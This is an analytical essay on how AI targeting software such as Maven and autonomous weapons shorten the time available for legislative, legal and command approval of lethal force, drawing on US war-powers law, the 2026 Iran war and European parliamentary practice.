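# Norms for authorising lethal force and the pace of war under AI

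## Who must approve lethal force, and how much time each approval assumes

Authorisation is permission to use force, whether for a whole war or one strike, given by a person or body with legal authority. Most states ask for several such permissions. A legislature votes, a head of government gives an order, a commander decides on each strike and a lawyer reviews it. Diplomats report to the United Nations Security Council and exchange messages with the adversary. Lawmakers and officers settled these steps when people set the pace at which one military decision or action followed another. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps find and track targets, and it is an open question how many of the approvals still fit into the time that remains.

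On 28 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up the approvals a unit needs before it can have a counter-drone weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should now finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and a requester who has heard nothing after 30 days must notify Hegseth's front office. These deadlines may have changed, since *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that he had issued a corrected version. By comparison, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the memorandum covers who may have the weapon and does not change the rules on firing it. Hegseth made a broader point two days after signing,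 when he told troops in Virginia, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### Three levels of authorisation

At the top level, a state decides to start or join a war. Depending on the constitution, that decision belongs to a legislature, a president, a cabinet or some combination of them. At the middle level, political leaders give commanders general authority in advance, specifying the enemy, the area and the circumstances in which a unit may fire without asking again. Armed forces call the written version rules of engagement. Authority granted for an event that may never happen, such as an attack, is usually called pre-delegation. At the bottom level, somebody approves one strike on one target.

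*Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) describes a US statute that divides decisions among three levels. In 2018, Congress authorised the president and the defence secretary to order the military's Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action" if they find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is running a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. Congress thus decided once, for four named states. The president and the secretary decide for each campaign, and Cyber Command carries out the individual operations. The secretary must report to the defence committees within 48 hours.

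An arrangement like this puts slow deliberation first so that action can be quick. It works as long as lower-level decisions do not add up to one that should be made at the top. Deeks worries that two automated cyber systems, each responding to the other, could carry their governments into hostilities that neither chose, well before the 48 hours ran out. When she wrote, very few known cyber operations had done damage on the scale of a use of force, and she cites scholars who think the fear of escalation is overblown.

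The table shows how much time each of the main approvals assumes. The War Powers Resolution is a 1973 US law that limits how long a president may fight without Congress. The Resolution's figures and the word "immediately" come from legal texts; the other entries are rough.

| Approval | Who acts | Time it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote before a war | Legislature | Days or weeks of debate |
| Report and approval under the War Powers Resolution | President, then Congress | 48 hours to report; 60 days to win approval or withdraw |
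| Report of self-defence to the Security Council | The state that used force | "Immediately" after acting |
| Message to the adversary | Leaders and diplomats | Long enough for the other side to read it and answer |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | Before the fighting |
| Nuclear launch order | Head of state or government | Minutes |
| Decision on one strike, with legal review | Commander and legal adviser | Hours or days for a planned target; minutes for a sudden one |

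### Decision support, autonomy and the loop

AI most directly affects the bottom level, where it takes two forms. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and suggests targets or options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A weapon may find and track targets, rank them, bring them to the operator's attention and pick the moment to fire, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator chose the individual target or "specific target group". Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

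In the more familiar terms, a human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first arrangement to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and the second to the class it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The difference matters for tempo because, if the person responds too slowly, the weapon does not fire under the first arrangement but does under the second.

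The same drone can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and a drone of this type can carry out a whole mission by itself. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An army could presumably switch between the two arrangements by changing an order. This autonomy does not require recent AI. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone that found and destroyed radar transmitters unaided, dates from the early 1990s.

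Approvals can also become outdated. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person approved the formation as a target on the assumption that it would still be a formation 20 minutes later. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether that approval still allows the swarm to hunt the tanks one by one.

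The department also has a slower check, and has already made exceptions to it for speed. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and if they target equipment, not people. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or any system that is not itself a weapon. Read literally, that exempts much decision-support software, including software that proposes targets all day to an officer who approves them. Just Security makes a related point about the 2026 war in Iran, where AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired, while the Pentagon's definitions focus on the weapon.

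### Why legislatures were supposed to be slow

Hegseth's memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. The framers of the US Constitution, by contrast, wanted Congress to slow down wars of choice, though not the response to an emergency. *Chaining the Dog of War* (Ginsburg, 2014) recounts that their draft first let Congress "make" war, and that James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed "declare" instead so that a president could still repel a sudden attack.

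Ginsburg takes two arguments for legislative deliberation from those debates and from later research on why states fight. One is that deliberation helps screen out bad wars, by which he means wars that do not serve the national interest. A government that wants a war has to present its evidence to people who did not propose the war and who may gain by finding fault with it, and bad wars should fail that test more often than good ones. The delay does little harm when nobody is attacking.

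The other argument, signalling, treats war as a failure of bargaining. If two states in a dispute both knew how strong and determined the other was, they could usually agree on something close to the outcome of a war without fighting one. They often do not know, and because each has reason to bluff, threats alone prove little. A vote after open debate is harder to fake, because a government without support at home may lose it. An adversary that sees the government win has more reason to take the threat seriously, and may accept a compromise.

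Both arguments depend on having enough time, and signalling needs more than screening. Screening is complete once the legislature has voted, but a signal must then reach the adversary, who has to reconsider and reply before anyone fires. If a crisis lasts only an afternoon, a legislature that managed to vote within hours might still screen the war, though badly, but its vote would do very little as a signal.

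Ginsburg accepts that more deliberation is not always better. It slows decisions and blurs accountability, since voters cannot easily tell whom to blame for a decision that several bodies shared. He allows that a country with powerful and hostile neighbours may do better with a freer executive. The evidence for deliberation's benefits is also indirect. By one count he cites, democracies win more than three quarters of their wars and over 93 percent of those they start, roughly what one would expect if screening worked. But other scholars dispute that democracy confers the advantage, and the count compares types of state, so it cannot isolate the effect of a vote. In *Rational War and Constitutional Design*, Nzelibe and Yoo (2006) object that nobody has produced data showing that prior approval by Congress leads to better war policy. They also think the signal's value depends on the kind of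 regime that receives it. The case for deliberation is therefore an argument about incentives, which seems good but which nobody has adequately tested.

### Norms, laws and erosion

A norm is a shared expectation about who must approve force and how, whether or not a law states it. Unlike a law, which stands until a legislature repeals it, a norm lasts only as long as people in office expect to suffer some consequence for ignoring it. In the standard example, British governments have accepted since 2011 that the House of Commons should debate a military deployment beforehand, except in emergencies, though no statute requires them to allow it.

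Directive 3000.09 falls somewhere between the two. It is a written rule that binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in a memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would instead write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the senators did not define.

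Erosion means that a rule stays on paper while the practice it described disappears. Declarations of war are the clearest example. Constitutions still assign the power to declare war, even recent ones, and Ginsburg suspects that the drafters of those copied the clause from older texts. But states have almost stopped using the power. He counts five declarations or acknowledgements of war worldwide between 1990 and 2014, and the US Congress last declared war during the Second World War. The reasons he gives are unrelated to computers. Under the UN Charter, the law depends on whether force is used, whatever the parties call it, so a declaration no longer has much legal effect. Declaring war also gives up the advantage of surprise.

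In other cases it is harder to tell whether a practice has eroded, partly because it may never have been well established. Super (2026), in *A Different Approach to War Powers Regulation*, sees a decline over several decades in Congress's power to declare war, and calls the US attacks on Venezuela and Iran its "death knell". Waxman, in *War Powers Reform*, notes that presidents have used force without explicit approval since the earliest years of the republic. Both could be right if the practice was inconsistent from the start and then got worse. One form of control can also replace another. Ginsburg finds that more constitutions now let legislatures approve or revoke the orders of a commander-in-chief, and that the share giving legislatures some role in war has not fallen. However, he coded constitutional texts and had no data on how often legislatures blocked anything, so his figures cannot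 show whether anyone follows the rules.

Speed is one of several possible explanations for the erosion of approval norms. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), argues that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, while algorithms compress hours of human deliberation into seconds or less. He offers no measurements, and the claim is too broad to accept or reject as a whole, so each type of approval has to be checked separately to see whether it fails for lack of time or for other reasons. Lack of time would be the reason if an attack were over before a person could read the request for permission. It was not the reason in the 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, which President Clinton continued for more than two months without a vote of Congress to authorise it. His administration interpreted a spending act as permission.

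## How AI shortens the path from finding a target to striking it

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US military counts six: find something that may be a target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and with what to hit it, engage it, and assess the damage. A commander gives approval at the fourth step, called "target". EGIC's *A Remodelled War at Scale* pairs every step with some form of automation, from image recognition at the start to software that estimates damage to civilians. Software speeds up gathering and moving information, which used to fill most of a targeting staff's day, but it does little to speed up anything that has to physically travel.

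### From a sensor to an order

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how the system puts many data feeds on one map. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.

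Finding targets used to be limited by a shortage of people to watch the footage from all the cameras. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Image-recognition models now draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the boxes.

Staff then had to confirm what they had found by comparing the image with radar data, intercepted signals and written reports, which were kept in separate systems and sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven shows the data on a single map, which removes much of the work of gathering it.

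Once an operator picks a target, the Maven software ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request for approval goes through Maven to the officers who must decide. Units without Maven seek and grant permission by hand, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). After a person approves, the Army's version sends the target data and the order to fire directly to the artillery's computers, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do all this in eight or nine systems. By September he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

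An air raid is more complex than an artillery strike because it also needs crews, tankers, escorts and radio frequencies, and US planners start work on each day of raids 72 hours ahead. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examine each stage of this cycle to see where a system like Maven could save time, though the system they propose does not exist yet. The table follows their account except in the top and bottom rows, which cover stages they leave aside and are inferred from the kind of work involved.

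| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Where software could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders set objectives | 72 to 60 | Hardly anywhere, since this is a choice among aims |
| Staff build a ranked target list | 60 to 36 | Keeping target lists and no-strike lists current in one place |
| Planners match weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | Scheduling aircraft, which might fall from 12 to 18 hours to a few; choosing weapons still takes experienced people |
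| Staff write and send the orders | 18 to 12 | Nearly all the drafting, but not the review |
| Crews fly the missions | From 0, for 24 hours | Hardly anywhere |

Planners lock the target list 36 hours before flights begin. A few aircraft wait on call for targets that turn up later, but dozens of late additions are hard to handle because moving one aircraft changes the plan for its tankers and escorts. Software that reworked the schedule in minutes would remove most of this difficulty. Another advantage of speed is that a shorter gap between approval and strike leaves less time for the approval to go out of date. Shared lists could also prevent some errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that staff working from an old spreadsheet may strike a site that a colleague has already moved to the no-strike list.

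Software barely shortens other parts of the timetable. A president still has to decide whether to fight and for what, and ships, aircraft and ammunition still have to reach the region. In the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command relied on Maven throughout, yet its orders to aircrews were typically for missions two days ahead, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*.

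### More targets per day, or less time for each

The number of targets a force strikes in a day can change separately from the time a person spends deciding on each one, though accounts of faster war often confuse the two. Ten officers who each take six minutes per target decide on 100 targets an hour, and a hundred officers working at the same pace decide on 1,000. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. A single person would have to make a decision every 3.6 seconds to reach that rate, but nobody proposes that, and no one has shown that the Army has met the goal.

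Probasco also supplied the most widely quoted measurement. In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. She drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on watching one exercise. She withheld operational details because the Army was using the system, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. It also measures only the staff needed for the same performance, so it does not show how long anyone looked at a target.

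Cukor's estimate suggests that if software did all the gathering, the same analysts could handle about 33 times as many targets while giving each one as much analysis as before. That is an upper limit based on a rough recollection, and Cukor has reason to be proud of the programme. Still, it means that a tenfold rise in targets need not reduce the time for judgement. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites the scholar Anthony King for a related view, that military AI is best understood as a matter of how an organisation arranges its work.

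CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but gives no baseline. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials counted more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, which leaves roughly 330 a day for the second, third and fourth days. Stanley put the whole air war at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

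These counts are consistent and suggest that the first day was exceptional. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, the previous head of Central Command, said his staff had built a system for striking "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". The campaign averaged about a third of that rate. The opening day is also a poor test of tempo, because armed forces compile lists of targets in peacetime and can use them all at once.

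Outsiders have had little chance to check how much of this pace was due to AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed, and the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples from the war. Officials have been more willing to publish usage figures, which are good evidence of how widely the military has adopted the software but little evidence of how fast it carries out strikes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of personnel using Maven rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000.

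### How long one decision takes

The evidence on time per decision is thinner, and much of it comes from people with something to promote. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, also speaks of shortening a kill chain from hours to seconds. Cooper's own orders to aircrews have a two-day horizon, so the speedup to seconds presumably applies to particular steps, such as searching a database, rather than the whole chain.

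Most of the other evidence comes from unnamed sources. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it a further five times faster. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven and Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. They described the result as "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

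Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the inquiry into that strike. They said that before the war with Iran, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and that work which had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts took days. Unless Central Command assigned many more people, each target got less attention. Software may have made this pace possible, but someone still had to decide to allow only days for the checks.

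Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* repeats what an Israeli intelligence source told the Guardian about using Lavender in Gaza. At one stage, the software identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The source reported spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". This is one person's account of one stage of the war, not of the whole army's practice. If it is accurate, the checks took well under an hour a day, so the number of targets alone does not explain why they were so short. The source felt that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval", and the unit seems not to have thought longer checks worth the time.

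The evidence from Ukraine shows more clearly that AI is used in targeting than that it makes strikes faster. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) examines how the US force assisting Ukraine used data and AI to select targets in 2022. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Delta, a system that Ukraine's own forces have, but give no figure for its speed. A drone crew that finds and strikes its own targets can skip much of the staff work that Maven shortens, so software of this kind may contribute little to the pace of Ukraine's drone units. Testing that would require timings from the units.

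*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, is one of the few outside studies of what Maven did in practice. It notes that the number of US strikes aided by Maven's algorithms since they arrived in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 remains classified. In Somalia, where the software arrived the same month, it found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased afterwards, although that alone does not show that the software was the cause. The study concerns accuracy more than pace, but it bears on the common claim that targeting can be faster without being less careful. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", based mainly on official demonstrations and Palantir's own documents.

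### Why each side wants to be faster

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation while its opponent is still judging it, so the opponent's decision is already out of date when it is made. Commanders on both sides therefore expect to lose if they are slower, and try to speed up. Once both are faster, neither has gained an advantage, but both have less time to check what they are doing. Both would like that time back, but neither wants to slow down alone.

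Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that when each side thinks waiting leaves it more vulnerable, each has a reason to strike first even if neither wants a war. The loop explains why a force wants to be fast once the fighting has begun, but fear of waiting might also lead it to start the fighting early. This danger is greatest where automated systems respond to each other.

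Pentagon leaders have made speed a goal of their AI strategies. In its 2023 *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, the Department of Defense promised that leaders and troops would be able to make "rapid, well-informed decisions". Officials presented speed and care as compatible. In remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, spoke of "fast and responsible" development and argued that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems".

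Hegseth shifted the balance toward speed in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, issued by what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant systems that do not quite do what their users intend. The speed he wanted was mostly in procurement. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. One of the seven projects he ordered does concern combat, with AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and he asked for measurements of "operational cycle-time". The memorandum is strong evidence that he would trade caution for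 speed in buying and fielding AI, but weaker evidence that he wants officers to spend less time on each strike.

Other states are building similar systems. Britain is developing a "Digital Targeting Web", which General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped to write its defence review, prefers to call a "digital kill web", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. Chinese strategists, according to Watson, want AI in their command systems so that their forces can act before an adversary organises a response. Competition between rivals could explain these projects, but so could other motives. Britain has no need to outpace the United States, its ally, and any army might want software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000.

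The war with Iran fits poorly with the idea of a race. The Washington Post's sources valued the campaign's pace because it reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which would be a reason to move fast against any armed opponent, even one without comparable software.

The pressure also depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, so a slow force loses its chance, but an airfield stays where it is. The hurried checks that Bloomberg described were of buildings, airfields and bases, where delay matters least. A commander may still want to hit them all at once, before the enemy can disperse or reply, but that need not stop anyone from starting the checks earlier.

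### What keeps the pace down

Faster software tends to move the bottleneck to another step. Kurilla recalled that in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s, the military's ability to gather and analyse data limited the pace of operations. Better analysis, and later AI, lifted that limit, and the military then needed more people to review and approve the additional targets and to carry out the strikes. Without those people, there is less time for each approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how quickly software moves information may underestimate the people and time that judgement still requires. They add that the volume of information makes it harder for officers to double-check what they receive.

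Weapons can also run out. Because Maven lets artillery units find and hit targets faster, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect those units to use up their ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Staff still assemble ammunition orders by hand from stock reports that are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the department needs a better view of its munitions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Munitions shortages may partly explain why the campaign fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 340 a day, but so may a lack of worthwhile targets, and it is impossible to tell from the published counts how much each contributed. Computing power is another limit. Stanley told a conference that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the department could keep up with its own users' demand.

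A force can use the time it saves to deliberate rather than to strike sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that when software drafts a resupply plan in minutes, staff can use the spare hours to review it and compare alternatives. Similarly, if sensors and software reveal preparations for an attack an hour earlier, leaders could have an extra hour to decide. But they might not get much use from it. In Watson's hypothetical case, a system notices unusual fleet movements near a contested strait and within minutes presents leaders with response options and confidence scores, while nobody is yet sure what the ships are doing. Early warnings are often uncertain, and leaders who fear losing the advantage may act on them instead of using the hour to find out more.

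## Approval by a legislature before force is used

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Most other countries that require a vote beforehand also let the government act alone in an emergency. These exceptions cover cases in which the legislature cannot act soon enough, so as attacks get faster, the exceptions can apply more often without any change to their wording.

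### Repelling a sudden attack

The Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, included such an exception. A state could go to war only if nine of the thirteen states agreed in Congress, except to defend itself when the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay" (quoted in Ruhl, 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 also worried about speed. Charles Pinckney thought the House of Representatives would decide on war too slowly and wanted to leave the decision to the Senate, but the convention rejected his motion. Pierce Butler wanted to give the decision to the president, but no other delegate is on record as supporting him. The convention voted eight states to one to change the legislature's power from "make" war to "declare" war. Roger Sherman thought a president should be able to "repel and not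 to commence war", and George Mason said he was for "clogging rather than facilitating war".

The delegates left open how long a president's freedom to repel an attack lasts. When the ruler of Tripoli declared war in 1801, President Jefferson told Congress that without its approval he could not go "beyond the line of defense". Alexander Hamilton replied that a country under attack is already at war, so its president needs no vote to fight back. On Jefferson's view, faster weapons increase only the fighting that happens before Congress meets, because Congress can then take over the decision. On Hamilton's view, a president could fight the rest of a war without a vote after an exchange of fire lasting a few seconds. Jefferson was less strict in practice. Ruhl notes that Jefferson's orders to the naval commander had already allowed offensive action if war broke out.

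Legislatures have become faster too. In April 1861, while Congress was out of session, President Lincoln blockaded the ports of the rebelling southern states, and Congress could not approve this until it reconvened in July. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's action by five votes to four. In 2001, as Ramsey and Waxman recount in *Delegating War Powers* (2023), Congress passed an authorisation of force within days of the attacks of 11 September. The exception for sudden attacks should therefore matter less in a week-long crisis than it did in Lincoln's time. But a missile or drone attack that lasts ten minutes is still over too quickly for any legislature to authorise a response.

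### "War in the constitutional sense"

President Truman used the need for speed to justify fighting the Korean War without a vote in Congress. In June 1950 he ordered air and naval forces to support South Korea against an invasion from the North, and consulted congressional leaders only the next day. His administration later claimed that repelling aggression "cannot wait upon congressional debate". *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, a legal study of how the executive branch interprets its powers, recounts that his advisers considered asking for a resolution in the days after the order. They decided against it, partly because friendly leaders in Congress feared that a request would undermine his claim that he did not need their approval. Speed may explain Truman's first order, but not why he never asked for a vote.

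Later presidents have had less need to argue that Congress was too slow, because their lawyers define war so that most operations fall outside it. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the executive branch, ask whether an operation serves an important national interest, and whether its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. A president needs a vote beforehand only if it would be a war in that sense. The office introduced this test publicly in the 1990s, and Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* notes that administrations of both parties have used it. In *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), the office applied the test and concluded that President Obama could join the bombing without prior approval.

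The office reserves the word "war" for "prolonged and substantial military engagements", usually ones that expose US personnel to significant risk over a long period. Its lawyers look at how much armed resistance US forces will meet, how many casualties they will suffer or inflict, and how easily the fighting could spread. Using ground troops makes an operation more likely to count as war because they are hard to withdraw. Aircraft and missiles can strike from far away and stop at any time, and a weak enemy has little means of hitting back. Almost every factor therefore weighs against classing a few weeks of bombing such an enemy as war, even if the bombing destroys a great deal.

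The office stretched the test further in a memorandum dated 23 December 2025, which approved the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares it with two earlier opinions. In 1994 the office approved a deployment of ground troops to Haiti, partly because no bombing would precede it. In 2011 it approved the bombing of Libya, partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela operation combined bombing with ground troops, and the lawyers expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. They reasoned that even the loss of the whole strike force would probably not amount to a war, comparing it with the 40,934 casualties they counted for the United States in Vietnam. They wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war.

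Judges rarely examine such reasoning. Ruhl finds that since 1973 they have dismissed nearly every suit brought to stop a president's use of force. Jack Goldsmith, who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, calls its opinions "promiscuously permissive" in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, and says the only limit it acknowledges is the nature, scope and duration test. The government can also avoid that test by arguing that it is continuing an existing conflict and not starting a new war. The State Department's legal adviser made this argument about the bombing in the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026).

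The test favours the kind of war that AI makes easier, though nobody designed it with AI in mind. Uncrewed weapons put fewer Americans at risk, and faster targeting shortens a campaign without making it smaller. At the rate of the air war on Iran, about 340 targets a day, a force hits some 4,800 targets in two weeks. At a tenth of that rate, it would need 20 weeks. The destruction is the same, but the fast campaign looks less like a war to a lawyer who concentrates on duration. A careful lawyer would correct for this when assessing scope, and would also count the other side's casualties.

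However, the test also requires the lawyers to consider whether a limited strike could escalate so quickly that Congress would in effect lose its chance to decide. In 2018, when they approved strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites, they noted that the armed forces had avoided places where Russian troops were stationed and had used existing channels to prevent clashes. More operations should need a vote if automated weapons on both sides make escalation harder to predict, or if the enemy is strong. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* cites war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which China and the United States fought over Taiwan. The United States suffered 6,900 to 10,000 casualties in the first four weeks, a daily rate nearly four times that of Korea and Vietnam, and even short delays in its response often did serious damage. The test would probably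 require a vote for such a war, where waiting for one would do the most harm. The study predicts that policymakers will press the lawyers to loosen the test, and argues that prior approval by statute would be safer.

### How Germany, Britain and France handle urgency

Germany has the strictest of these three systems. According to Deeks, its Constitutional Court has held that parliament must approve in advance any deployment of the armed forces abroad for purposes other than defence. When there is "imminent danger" the government may act first, but it must then promptly ask parliament for approval. This suits a deployment that lasts for months, but if two automated forces fought a battle that ended within a day, parliament could vote only after it was over.

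By a convention dating from 2011, the UK government holds a debate in the House of Commons before taking military action, except in emergencies. In 2013 the government asked the Commons to approve action in Syria, and the Commons refused. In 2018 a later government bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting Parliament. Deeks infers that governments will follow the convention only when they plan an action in advance and send forces on the offensive. Even this may overstate compliance, since the 2018 strikes were planned and hit fixed sites. Ministers may have skipped the debate to keep the timing secret, which is a different reason from lack of time.

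France's legislative controls apply after an intervention has begun. The government must tell the National Assembly within three days that it has intervened abroad. The Assembly may debate the intervention but votes only if it lasts longer than four months, when the government must ask for permission to continue. The 38-day air war on Iran lasted less than a third of that time, so a French government could fight a campaign of the same length without needing a vote.

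Approval afterwards is a weaker check than approval beforehand, even when the war is slow. Once troops are in the field, legislators who vote to bring them home risk seeming unpatriotic, so few do. Deeks sees more room for criticism when the fighting ends quickly or involves few troops. A short automated war would meet both conditions, so legislators could condemn it freely, but they would be too late to stop it.

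### What autonomous cyber operations do to oversight

Deeks asked in 2020 what happens to legislative control when software answers a cyberattack by attacking in return. She first argues that legislators may not know such software exists. Budget laws do not list every weapon, and Congress struggled for months to see the classified memorandum that sets out who approves offensive cyber operations. Legislators who do know about the software may not understand it, as even some officials who run complex systems do not understand them. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence admitted that parts of the National Security Agency had lacked a shared understanding of how their own telephone-records programme worked, and had misdescribed it to the court that supervised the programme.

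There may also be no opportunity to consult the legislature before software carries out a cyberattack. Software that only blocks intrusions on its owner's network raises no problem, because that falls within the power to repel attacks. Software that enters other networks and does serious damage is more likely to escalate a dispute or hit the wrong party, and once a state has switched it on, nobody can ask the legislature about a particular operation. US law would seldom require anyone to ask even if they could, because an exchange of cyberattacks puts few soldiers in danger and so almost never counts as war under the nature, scope and duration test.

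Review afterwards is also hard. Investigators would have to reconstruct what two programs did to each other and explain it to legislators who are not engineers. Reporters could not visit a battlefield or interview soldiers. If the software relies on machine learning, its makers may not be able to explain why it acted as it did. Deeks allows that this could improve, since software built to record and explain its choices might be easier to audit than a human.

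### Whether the argument holds for missiles and drones

Physical force takes longer to prepare because ships and aircraft need time to reach a war, and this weakens the point about consultation. The lawyers finished their Venezuela memorandum eleven days before the raid of 3 January 2026, and Just Security notes that the administration had threatened Iran for weeks before the bombing began. In both cases Congress had time to debate. An open debate about seizing Maduro would have warned him. This is a serious objection to a vote, but it concerns secrecy and would apply equally to a slow operation.

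Lack of time becomes an obstacle to legislative approval when automated weapons already face each other, for example when a warship's defences meet a swarm of drones. Shooting down a drone is like blocking an intrusion on one's own network, and no legislature would want to vote on it. The danger arises if the same system also fires at the launch site. That site may be in another country, and whoever launched the drone may not work for that country's government. The system could then start a war within seconds, a power the framers of the US Constitution wanted to keep from presidents. A legislature that wants a say in that decision has to vote before the system is deployed.

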